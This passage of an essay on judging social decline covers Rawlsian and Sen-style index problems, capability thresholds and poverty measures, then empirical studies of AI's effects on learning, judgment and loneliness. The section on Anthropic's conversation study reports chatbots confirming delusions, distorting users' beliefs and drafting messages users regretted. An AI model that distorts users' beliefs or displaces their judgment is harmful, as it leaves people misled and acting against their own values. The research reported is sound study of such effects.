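where λ is the speed at which it learns. Since it relies on the person's past, it tends to hold them back. In a simple case, E moves at a constant speed *v*, everyone is alike and there are no random shifts. It then follows from the equations that people's values settle at a distance of

*v* × (1 + α/λ) / *w*

behind E, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and *w* is the rate at which people learn from their surroundings. If α equals λ, the distance is twice what it would be without the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues warn that assistants with a strong, unchanging pull could lock people into values that no longer suit their situation, and they recommend assistants that adapt.

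Their warning also applies to a list of goods. If the early residents had written a list that nobody could revise, it would have kept the servants out of the hall. But an observer cannot use the model to judge whether a change of values is an improvement, because it scores values only by how well they fit current conditions. If those conditions stop rewarding self-government, a resident who still cares about it gets a low score, and her neighbours' scores rise as they forget it. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that people ought to adapt, and they say resisting some social processes may be morally necessary. An observer of decline has to judge the conditions as well as people's adjustment to them.

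### Agreement with people not yet born

Rawls's overlapping consensus is among people who live at the same time, though he expects it to last for generations. A baseline for decline has to work between people who will never meet, including the dead, who cannot revise their views, and the unborn, who have none yet. Each generation also shapes the next through its schools, laws and example, so it could produce agreement with its own list by raising children who know no other. Such agreement would be no better evidence than the contentment of the valley's later residents.

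In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that generations are independent of one another. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and he calculated that every law should lapse after nineteen years. On this view the early residents had no authority over their successors, and later residents of the valley could discard the whole list. This is plausible for laws but less so for judgments of decline, because those judgments don't coerce anyone. A later generation can refuse to restore the school board and still admit that it has lost something.

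Rawls deals with fairness between generations when he asks how much each should save for the next. In his later work, the people behind the veil of ignorance do not know which generation they belong to, and they must choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. A baseline could be chosen in a similar way, by asking which goods people would want every earlier generation to have preserved if they did not know whether they would live in the early valley or the late one. They would probably include health, literacy, personal safety and a say over their institutions, because a person can ignore a say she does not want but cannot easily recover one that was lost before she was born. They would have less reason to want a particular hall or form of meeting preserved.

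This is agreement among imagined people, and it has the same limits as the original position. It assumes that members of all generations regard one another as equals, but the early residents did not regard even their own servants that way. It also does not settle how much a generation should give up to preserve a good that its successors may not want. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a similar problem within a single life. According to Tomašev and colleagues, he argues that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. One could combine the values of generations in the same way, but someone living now would have to choose the weights. Future people will also vastly outnumber present ones if humanity survives for long, and nobody knows what most of them will value.

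A narrower agreement requires fewer guesses about what later people will value. Whatever they value, they will need to be able to find mistakes in their own list. That means being able to read, to learn what earlier people had, to criticise those in power without fear, and to change an arrangement they decide is wrong. A generation that loses the ability to question its institutions may be unable to discover that this was a loss, whereas one that gives up playing the fiddle can take it up again if it keeps the instruments and some recordings. So even people who expect their descendants to disagree with them have reason to protect these abilities more strictly than the rest of the list, and to put the burden of proof on anyone who would remove them.

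The devout resident can accept this argument without admiring critical reflection, an ideal that many of the people Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed were suspicious of. She may not want her grandchildren to question everything, but if their generation abandons her faith, she will want some of them to be able to read her scriptures, ask why people in the valley gave them up, and return to the faith.

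## Comparing one society at two dates

If the two generations of the valley agree on one list of goods and nobody lowers its thresholds, an observer can record how much of each good people have at each date. Judging whether the valley as a whole has declined is harder, because health rose while influence fell, and the generations disagree about which matters more.

In a milder version of the valley example, the regional authority now sometimes acts on residents' comments, so they have lost only part of their say over their institutions. The observer scores health and residents' say from 0 to 10. Between the earlier date and the later one, the health score rises from 5 to 7 and the score for residents' say falls from 7 to 5.

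### Dominance

Dominance lets an observer rank some states of a society before deciding how much each entry matters. For example, a valley at (7, 8) would be better than the earlier valley under any weights that give both goods some value. Sen calls this ranking the dominance partial ordering. It is partial because it leaves many pairs unranked, including (5, 7) and (7, 5).

Sen expects dominance to be useful for comparing the very rich with the very poor, and for periods in which everything improves or everything gets worse. In his example of early industrial Britain, the death rate fell quite steadily between 1780 and 1820, while measures of working-class prosperity showed little rise. On those two goods, 1820 ranks above 1780, since one improved and the other did not fall. Between 1820 and 1840 prosperity seems to have risen a little, but the death rate stopped falling and began to rise,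 so dominance cannot rank 1820 against 1840.

A longer list makes dominance rarer. If two goods were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other, they would move in the same direction half the time. Ten such goods would all move together only 2 times in 1,024. Real goods are often correlated, which makes dominance more common than these figures suggest, but an observer who uses Nussbaum's ten items will still leave more pairs of dates unranked than one who looks only at health and income.

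Every entry must also be something people are better off having more of, however much they already have. Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, give the example of calories, which a person might want more of up to 2,500 a day and less of beyond that. Similarly, residents may be better off with one public meeting a month than with none, but worse off with three a week. Sen thinks this problem mostly affects things that are useful rather than good in themselves, and that observers can usually avoid it by looking for the good they serve. In the valley, that means scoring how much say residents have, not the number of meetings.

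### Sen's intersection approach

People who cannot agree on exact weights may agree that the weights lie within certain limits. Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on say, so that a state's overall score is

w × health + (1 − w) × say

The later valley at (7, 5) scores higher than the earlier one at (5, 7) only if w is above 0.5. If people agree only that w lies between 0.3 and 0.6, they cannot tell which valley scores higher. But if health had risen to 8 and residents' say had fallen only to 6, the later valley would score higher for any w above 0.25, which includes the whole agreed range. Even residents who regret the lost influence would then have to accept that the later valley was better overall.

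Sen's *intersection approach* keeps only the judgments that all admissible weights share. Dominance is the limiting case, in which any positive weights are admissible. With a narrower range of weights, an observer can rank more pairs of dates.

Deciding whose weights should set the range is harder. Sen distinguishes *self-evaluation*, in which a person judges her standard of living by her own values, from *standard-evaluation*, in which an observer uses values that her society generally accepts. Standard-evaluation can work well at a single date. In a 1985 book, Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used questionnaires to ask people in Britain what they thought necessary, and the answers were uniform enough for them to conclude that about a seventh of the population fell below the minimum. But a society at two dates has two sets of accepted values. To be fair to both generations, an observer has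 to include the weights of each, so the range is widest where values have changed most, which is often where people argue about decline.

### Arrow's objection and Rawls's answer

The *index problem* is how to combine several goods into one ranking when people weigh them differently. Rawls faced it because he wanted to identify the least advantaged people in a society by their share of primary goods, and he tried to limit it. In the passage from *A Theory of Justice* that Fleurbaey quotes, he argues that a just society keeps basic liberties equal and opportunity fair, so nobody has to weigh these against anything else, and only authority, income and wealth vary between people. The more favoured groups often have more of each, so ranking them requires no precise weights. For the least advantaged, Rawls asks which combination of goods a representative member of the group would rationally prefer.

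Arrow objected that an index of primary goods is as hard to construct as a direct comparison of people's wellbeing. Rawls wrote in 1982 that the index does not measure a psychological attribute. He thought of it as part of a conception of justice, which made choosing it "a moral and practical problem". This is a good reply to the complaint that the index is inaccurate, but people still have to find the weights for the different goods.

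Rawls's simplifications also assume that the society is just, and an observer who suspects decline cannot assume that of either date. In the earlier valley, for example, servants did not have equal liberties. The least advantaged group may change between the two dates as well. Its representative might at first be a servant who would give up a good deal of income for a place in the hall, and later a frail widow who would rather have a bus to the clinic. Asking each what it would be rational to prefer would give two different sets of weights.

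The philosopher Richard Arneson framed the problem as a dilemma. If the index uses the same weights for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that someone else's idea of a good life determines how well off they are. If it uses each person's own weights, it seems to measure how well people satisfy their preferences, which Rawls had set out to avoid. The economist John Roemer thought a third option was possible, and Fleurbaey constructs one.

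### A ranking that runs in a circle

An observer might try to avoid choosing between the generations by ranking one state above the other when it has more of everything (dominance), and deferring to the people concerned when the change is mixed. In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, Pattanaik and Xu (2007) call this kind of deference *minimal relativism* and find that it conflicts with dominance.

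Suppose that earlier residents give say twice the weight of health, and later residents give health twice the weight of say. To an earlier resident (5, 7) is worth 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and (7, 5) is worth 7 + 2 × 5 = 17. To a later resident (5, 7) is worth 17 and (7, 5) is worth 19. Now take 0.1 off both scores in the state that each generation prefers. Earlier residents still prefer (4.9, 6.9), which is worth 18.7 to them, to (7, 5). Later residents still prefer (6.9, 4.9) to (5, 7). An observer who accepts both rules must then make four judgments:

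1. Earlier residents are better off at (4.9, 6.9) than they would be at (7, 5), by their own values.
2. Earlier residents at (7, 5) are better off than later residents at (6.9, 4.9), by dominance, because both scores are higher.
3. Later residents are better off at (6.9, 4.9) than they would be at (5, 7), by their own values.
4. Later residents at (5, 7) are better off than earlier residents at (4.9, 6.9), by dominance.

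The four judgments form a circle. Together they imply that earlier residents at (4.9, 6.9) are better off than themselves, so no consistent ranking can contain all four.

The result does not depend on these numbers. Pattanaik and Xu's proof needs only one pair of states that two groups rank in opposite orders, and a ranking that is *continuous*, meaning that a small enough loss never reverses a clear preference. An observer might give up the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Pattanaik and Xu also show that the conflict remains even if he insists only that rankings never run in a circle.

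All four judgments are about imaginary situations, because no earlier resident ever lived at (7, 5) and no later resident ever lived at (5, 7). An observer could refuse to make them for that reason, but he could not then ask whether the earlier residents would have accepted the exchange, and asking that is a natural way to find out whether the change was a decline by their values.

The same conflict can arise outside politics and wellbeing. Pattanaik and Xu take an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, in which a buyer prefers any car that is better in both comfort and style. When one car is more comfortable and the other more stylish, he gives comfort more weight if the cars are Mercedes and style more weight if they are Bentleys. His preferences cannot be both consistent and continuous. The make of car, like the generation in the valley example, changes the weights but does not affect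 dominance.

Fleurbaey proves a related theorem about when two principles are compatible. The *Pareto principle*, applied to one person, holds that someone who prefers one bundle of goods to another is better off with it. The second principle holds that a person who has more of every good than another person is better off. If the second principle covers all bundles, the two are compatible only when everyone ranks all bundles in the same order. If people's preferences may differ in any way, the second principle can cover only a set of bundles in which, of any two, one contains at least as much of every good as the other. In the valley, it could cover a series of states in which health and say rose together, but not a set that also included states with more of one and less of the other.

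Brun and Tungodden (1998), in *The indexing impasse*, reach a similar conclusion about the intersection approach as a whole, which they find incompatible with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. Tungodden and Vallentyne explain the connection in *Liberal Resourcism*. Every admissible set of weights gives each good some value, so anyone who accepts all the judgments that hold under every set also accepts dominance between people. An observer can still use Sen's approach consistently, as long as he never uses the generations' own verdicts to settle cases that the range of weights leaves open.

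These theorems suggest that dominance between people is more questionable than it looks. Tungodden and Vallentyne imagine a person with 100 oranges and one apple who cares almost exclusively for apples, and another with 99 oranges and no apples who cares almost exclusively for oranges. The first has more of both fruits, but it seems wrong to say that she is better off. By the same reasoning, a resident who cared above all about the old meetings could be worse off at (7, 5) than a resident who prizes health is at (6.9, 4.9).

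The fruit example is persuasive partly because it matters little whether someone prefers apples or oranges. A critic who thinks the later residents' weights are adaptive preferences would reject minimal relativism, and would again need an independent reason to value having a say.

### What each way out gives up

#### Leaving mixed changes unranked

An observer can rank by dominance alone and leave mixed changes unranked. This removes the circularity because he no longer uses either generation's weights. Sen is comfortable with this and writes that there is "no great failure in the inability to babble". He also thinks separate results can be more useful than a total. If people are better nourished but worse housed, that is worth knowing even if nobody can say whether they are better off overall. In the valley, the observer would report that people's health rose by two points and their say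 fell by two. The report would be accurate, but both sides already knew this when they began arguing.

Weakening dominance further would let him defer to people's own values in more cases. Pattanaik and Xu (2024), in *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, discuss such weaker criteria, including comparisons between very well-off and very badly-off people. These could help in comparing a famine year with a prosperous one, but neither date in the valley is at an extreme.

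Tungodden and Vallentyne propose comparing people only when their values have the same structure, even if different goods fill the same place in it. In the example, each generation gives one good twice the weight of the other, but the two generations favor different goods. On their proposal, earlier residents at (5, 7) are as well off as later residents at (7, 5), since each generation has 7 of the good it cares about most and 5 of the other, so the valley has neither improved nor declined. This result is fair to both sets of values. But the proposal would also hide decline in any society whose people came to prize whatever they had most of, as long as the new values had the same structure as the old. Tungodden and Vallentyne concede a different weakness, that relatively few people may have values that match in this way, which would leave most comparisons unresolved.

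#### Ignoring people's own weights

If the observer uses one set of weights for everyone, the circle cannot arise and he can rank any two dates, but the ranking then depends on which weights he chooses. The valley's total falls from 19 to 17 with the earlier residents' weights and rises from 17 to 19 with the later residents' weights.

Equal weights give a tie, with 12 points at each date, but the tie depends on his scales. If he scored health out of 10 and say out of 20, the earlier valley would get 5 for health and 14 for say, the later one would get 7 and 10, and equal weights would show a fall from 19 to 17. Surveys such as the one by Benjamin and colleagues can estimate people's weights, but only for people alive at the time. They can therefore show how the later residents weigh health against say, but not whether those weights should override their grandparents'.

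Objective-list theorists can accept this solution most easily, because their lists do not depend on what people want, but they would still have to defend particular weights. Supporters of an overlapping consensus give up more, because a citizen could reasonably accept that health and a say over institutions both belong on the list while her own doctrine rejects the observer's ranking of them.

#### One reference mix

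Fleurbaey keeps people's own weights and restricts dominance. The observer fixes a *reference mix* of goods, such as equal amounts of health and of say in decisions, and asks how much of this mix would leave a person as well off, by her own values, as she is now. A larger amount means she is better off.

For an earlier resident, one unit of each good is worth 1 + 2 = 3. Her actual situation is worth 19, so she would need 19 ÷ 3 = 6.33 units of the mix. A later resident also needs 6.33, so the two dates tie. Other mixes give other answers:

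| Reference mix (health : say) | Earlier residents at (5, 7) | Later residents at (7, 5) | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 6.33 | 6.33 | neither |
| 2 : 1 | 4.75 | 3.80 | earlier |
| 1 : 2 | 3.80 | 4.75 | later |

Perhaps surprisingly, a reference mix with a lot of health favours the generation that cares less about health, because its members would need more of that mix to make up for losing what they have. Using a mix with a lot of one good is therefore not a hidden preference for that good, and it would be easy to choose the wrong mix by accident.

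Dominance holds for people whose situations lie along the mix, but it can fail elsewhere. With equal amounts as the reference, anyone at (6, 6) is better off than anyone at (5, 5), whatever their values. But an earlier resident at (7, 5) needs 5.67 units and a later resident at (6.9, 4.9) needs 6.23, so the later resident counts as better off although both his scores are lower. The method avoids the circle by allowing dominance to fail in such cases.

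Fleurbaey proves that any continuous index that keeps this much dominance and respects people's preferences must depend only on how they rank situations, not on how satisfied they feel. This is an advantage in judging contented people, because the later residents would not score higher just for being happier with the same things, although they would still benefit if adaptation had changed the order of their preferences. The observer must also justify his reference mix to both generations. Tungodden and Vallentyne object that no single mix can be neutral between all the ways people weigh goods. A critic of the valley could find a decline by choosing a mix with plenty of health, and a defender could avoid that finding by choosing one with little.

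#### Absolute priority for a floor

The remaining option is to give up continuity. Suppose the observer sets a floor of 5 for say and holds that no gain in health can make up for falling below it. Later residents at (7, 5) are on the floor and, by their own values, better off than at (5, 7). At (6.9, 4.9) they are below the floor and therefore worse off than at (5, 7). The third judgment in the circle no longer holds, so the ranking is consistent.

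The drawback of a floor is that a loss of 0.1 matters enormously at one point on the scale and very little just above it. Tungodden and Vallentyne find it implausible to give one good absolute priority over another, because a large enough gain in one should be able to offset a small enough loss in the other. A floor is easier to defend than priority at every level, since people may be owed a minimum, as Nussbaum's rule against offsetting a shortfall in one capability with a surplus in another implies. But setting the minimum at 5 rather than 4.9 still needs a justification.

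If the floor is 4 instead, all four states in the example lie above it and the circle returns. A floor settles only the comparisons in which a society crosses it, and the observer needs another method for the rest. He may also find that a society has crossed two floors in opposite directions. In the original valley, many people died young at the earlier date, and nobody had any influence at the later date. If the valley was below the floor for health at the earlier date and below the floor for influence at the later one, he must rank the two floors, and the generations are likely to disagree about that too.

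### Counting people who fall short

Economists who measure poverty have a practical method for combining many floors into one number. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed it, and a version underlies the United Nations Development Programme's global Multidimensional Poverty Index. It applies one set of weights to everyone, so a circle cannot arise. It works as follows:

1. For each item on the list, the observer sets a threshold and records who is below it. These people are *deprived* in that item.
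2. He chooses a *cutoff*, which is the number of items a person must lack in order to count as poor.
3. He finds the share of the population who count as poor, and the average share of items that these people lack.
4. He multiplies the two shares.

The method suits the original valley, where no comment ever changes a decision. Suppose the valley has 100 residents at each date, and the observer uses Nussbaum's ten items with equal weights, counting only the political half of the tenth. At the earlier date, 25 people, mostly servants and members of the poorest families, lack four items each, including political control. The other 75 lack none. At the later date, 20 people lack four items each, again including political control, and the other 80 lack only political control.

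| Who counts as poor | Earlier date | Later date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who lack three items or more | 25% × 40% = 0.10 | 20% × 40% = 0.08 | falls by a fifth |
| People who lack at least one item | 25% × 40% = 0.10 | 100% × 16% = 0.16 | rises by three fifths |

With a cutoff of three, the calculation leaves out the 80 people who lack only political control. With a cutoff of one, everyone counts as poor at the later date, and the average person lacks 160 ÷ 100 = 1.6 of the ten items. Poverty by this definition has become four times as common but, on average, much less severe.

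Both cutoffs are defensible. A government that wants to find the households in most trouble has good reason to look for people who lack several things at once, and the global index similarly counts people as poor only if their deprivations carry at least a third of the total weight. But an observer who uses such a cutoff to judge social decline will miss any single loss that spreads through an otherwise comfortable population. A cutoff of one fits the idea that everyone is owed every item, but it counts a person who lacks only contact with animals and plants as poor, along with someone who lacks food, schooling and safety.

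The observer can also give political control more weight, and a small change in that weight can then reverse the result. Suppose a person counts as poor if the items she lacks carry at least 30 per cent of the total weight, and the nine other items share the remaining weight equally. If political control has a weight of 29 per cent, the measure falls from 0.13 to 0.11 between the two dates. At 30 per cent, the 80 residents who lack only political control also count as poor, and the measure rises from 0.13 to 0.35. No survey of values could settle weights to within a percentage point, so a critic who relied on the higher figure should also publish the lower one.

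It is more informative to break the total down by item than to argue over it. At the earlier date the residents have 100 deprivations between them, 25 of which are losses of political control. At the later date they have 160, of which 100 are losses of political control. Deprivations in the other nine items have fallen from 75 to 60. Defenders of the regional authority are right that all other deprivations, taken together, have fallen by a fifth, and critics are right that four times as many people now lack any political influence. The breakdown shows both sides how much of their disagreement is about the weight given to political control.

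The method also requires data on which deprivations fall on the same people. Pattanaik and Xu discuss a common problem in applied work, where each good has its own figures but nothing links them. Suppose an observer knows only that all 100 later residents lack political control and that 20 people lack each of three other items. If the same 20 people lack all three, the measure with a cutoff of three is 0.08. If a different 20 people lack each one, then 60 people lack two items, 40 lack one and nobody lacks three, so the measure is zero. With a cutoff of one, the measure is 0.16 in both cases because only the total number of deprivations matters. Old records of deaths, schooling and voting often do not identify individuals, so an observer comparing a society with its own past will often have to use a cutoff of one or guess at the overlap.

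Pattanaik and Xu argue instead that a person is deprived when her wellbeing as a whole is too low. On this view the 80 residents might not be deprived, since they are healthy, educated and secure. But judging each person's wellbeing as a whole requires weights for the ten goods, which raises the index problem again.

The calculation also leaves out changes above the thresholds. If the 75 earlier residents who lacked nothing also had unusually strong friendships or great skill in debate, and their grandchildren have only enough to meet the thresholds, the measure does not change. At least in the simple version that multiplies the two shares, it also leaves out how far people fall below a threshold. A resident whose comments the authority files unread and one whom the police would arrest for commenting both count as lacking political control, so the measure would be no higher if the regional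 authority became a tyranny.

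## Evidence on AI use, capability by capability

The valley and its scores are invented, but researchers have measured effects of AI on individuals. Nussbaum's list helps sort these measurements because it distinguishes losses that look alike in the data. If students write fewer essays themselves, a functioning has changed. If they can no longer write one, they have lost an internal capability. If schools stop teaching essays, or employers stop hiring people who are still learning to write them, students have lost an opportunity, whatever their talents. By Nussbaum's standard, society has failed them only if they end up below a threshold.

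### Applying the approach to AI

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) treats an AI tool as ethically controversial when it worsens people's central capabilities. The tool's effects depend on *conversion factors*, the conditions that let a person turn a resource into something she can do. These may be personal (reading skills), social (norms about girls' schooling) or environmental (climate and distance). A bicycle gives people many more options in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert. By the same reasoning, tutoring software probably helps pupils most when they read well and have a quiet room to work in, so an auditor would have to study the pupils as well as the software.

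Technology also acts indirectly, for instance when telemedicine changes the relationship between doctors and patients. It can also cause a form of baseline drift by changing what people think a capability is. Ratti and Graves give the example of social media, which have been shaping how people think about personal relationships and therefore about affiliation.

Ratti and Graves note that it is unclear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie. Their approach identifies which capabilities to examine but leaves others to decide how much loss is too much. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti 2025) distinguishes judging an AI system's purposes by an outside standard from building ethical commitments into its design. A 2019 United Nations roadmap took the first approach, evaluating whether AI systems serve existing development goals and human rights.

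The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Report 2025, *A Matter of Choice*, is about AI. These reports have drawn on Sen's ideas since 1990. The 2025 report argues that AI's effect on people's lives depends on choices that societies make, and recommends an economy in which people work with AI rather than compete against it. In its survey of people in 21 countries, about half thought AI could automate their jobs, while six in ten expected it to improve their employment prospects. These answers show what people expect of AI, which is weaker evidence than measurements of how it has affected them.

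### Judgment in conversations with a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that the AI assistant was interfering with something close to Nussbaum's practical reason. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgments that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. Suppose a woman wants to protect a forest from developers and asks an AI to draft her public comment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, she has acted against her values, even though she was capable of writing the comment herself.

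A person's values are rarely clear from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user handing over a moral decision. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, which is loose agreement on a scale with only four steps.

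The most common severe problem was potential distortion of a user's beliefs, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and of having acted against their values in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a distorted value judgment. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets a decision may never tell the chatbot.

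About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment. For software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, the figure was under 1 per cent.

Most of this is evidence of a changed functioning. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities, and do not count every lost skill as disempowering. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where he wants. A few conversations suggest something worse. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first, and one cluster of conversations included the statement "my brain cannot hold structure alone". A person in that condition is below any plausible threshold for practical reason. But the analysis covers single conversations, so it cannot show whether the chatbot caused the condition. Illness or bereavement may have caused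 it, and the chatbot may be part of how the person copes. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on the AI, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

Users gave approving ratings more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but users who had acted against their values and noticed it were much less approving. Satisfaction was therefore a poor guide to harm, as it was among the widows near Calcutta. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

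Because the definition refers to each person's own values, it doesn't count someone as disempowered if she sincerely wants an adviser to make her decisions and gets good ones. This sensibly avoids insulting devout or deferential people, but it would also miss one kind of decline. If a whole generation came to value deferring to AI, the measured rate of disempowerment could fall while people became much less able to judge for themselves.

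### Learning with AI and working without it

Randomized trials of learning come closer to testing an internal capability, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can do alone.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classrooms took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with a chatbot like the ordinary ChatGPT, a second with a version that had teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third, according to Knowledge at Wharton, with only traditional resources such as the textbook. The first chatbot raised practice grades by 48 per cent and the second by 127 per cent. All the students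 then worked without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In two of them, American adults solved about a dozen fraction problems online, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave them three more problems. The third experiment tested reading comprehension. In all three experiments, people did worse alone after having AI help.

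Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards and another a week later.

| Study | Help while practising | Later result without AI | Result of the group that never had AI |
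|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | ordinary chatbot | grades 17% lower than the other group's | – |
| Bastani and colleagues | tutor that gives hints | most of that harm avoided | – |
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | chatbot with the answers | 57% solved | 74% solved |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | chatbot with the answers | 71% solved | 77% solved |
| Contractor and Reyes, same day | any AI tool | about 63.5% correct | 56.3% correct |
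| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | any AI tool | about 53.9% correct | 50.0% correct |

#### Why the results differ

Some of the differences come from weaknesses in the studies. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved too few of the practice problems. People who couldn't do fractions could pass this check if they had the AI, so the AI group probably kept more weak participants. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the estimated gain by almost half. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but by then the gain was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.068).

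How people used the AI seems to matter more. In the second fraction experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. Among the undergraduates who used AI, 61 per cent used it only to help them work, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 9 per cent only had it do the work for them. This last group handed in much better essays than students without AI, but a week later their unaided essays were no better. People chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect differences between the people themselves.

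Pay may partly explain the different choices. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on correct answers, which gave them little reason to work through a fraction problem themselves. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay did depend on their performance. Both situations exist outside the laboratory, and the first resembles homework that a student just wants to finish.

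None of these trials shows that AI destroyed a skill people already had. The AI group more likely missed practice than lost an ability. Adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, and much of the AI group had mainly read answers while the other group practised on a dozen problems. In the first experiment, the AI group also gave up more readily, skipping 20 per cent of the final problems against 11 per cent in the other group. In the second, the difference was too small to rule out chance. If missing a little practice has this effect in one session, years of missed practice could prevent people from developing an internal capability, but no trial has lasted long enough to test this extrapolation.

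#### Ten years of mathematics homework

The closest thing to evidence over years is an observational study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). It used records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs several of the researchers. The study compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require them to manipulate a plot on the screen.

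In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31 per cent for high-school students and 9 per cent for middle-school students, but did not fall for ten- and eleven-year-olds. In placement tests for college mathematics, the drop in time appeared only when students worked unsupervised. This is hard to explain unless many unsupervised students were using AI.

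Spending less time on homework is only a change in functioning, and it would be welcome if students learned as much. Supervised test results suggest they learned less, as the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. *Odds* are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a fall of this size would lower a 60 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent.

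This is the strongest evidence here that a large group of people has not acquired part of an internal capability. But it rests on 6,698 answers, the plausible fall in the odds ranges from 2 to 44 per cent, and nobody observed which students used AI. The comparison may also become less useful because AI systems are getting better at reading graphs and operating software. If students start using AI for both kinds of problem, the gap between the two kinds could close even while students learn less of both.

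#### Gains, and who gets them

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a university physics trial by Kestin and colleagues in which a specially designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. It also cautions against reading the Turkish result too generously, because a tutor that avoids harm has not necessarily improved what students can do alone.

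A threshold concerns the people at the bottom, so an observer of decline should ask where in the distribution the gains and losses fall, which averages can conceal. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reports a trial in which Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The average effect was zero, but weaker entrepreneurs did worse and stronger ones did better. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, AI mainly helped students in the middle and barely changed the lowest scores. According to Contractor and Reyes, one study found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, while another found that adults with less education kept some of their gains.

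It is therefore unclear whether anyone has fallen below a threshold of education. A poor grade on a few weeks of school mathematics does not make someone inadequately educated. The college placement tests do have a practical threshold, since they decide who may take a mathematics course that counts towards a degree. But a fall in the odds of answering individual questions correctly is not enough to work out how many students were kept out as a result.

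The opportunity to learn may have widened for people who have no good teacher, since they can now get an explanation at any hour. It could also narrow for students who never use AI, if their teachers use it poorly. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes an experiment that Sungu, one of Bastani's co-authors, has since run with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in Turkish private schools. He thinks the teachers used AI simply to produce homework and lesson plans, and barely improved what it wrote. The study is a draft and has not yet passed peer review.

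### Company and loneliness

Loneliness is a feeling and differs from a lack of affiliation, since someone with many friends may be lonely and a hermit may not be. Most experiments measure loneliness, though several also include questions about contact with other people.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether the chatbot replied in text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether people talked to it about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Neither the reply format nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

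This final account is more cautious than the March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, which reported some effects of voice and topic. Critics who cite the trial as proof that chatbots make people lonely are relying on the correlation. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the researchers could compare kinds of chatbot but could not compare having one with having none. Four of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

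*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for 21 days with people who played word games. It found that the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. Participants who thought of the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends.

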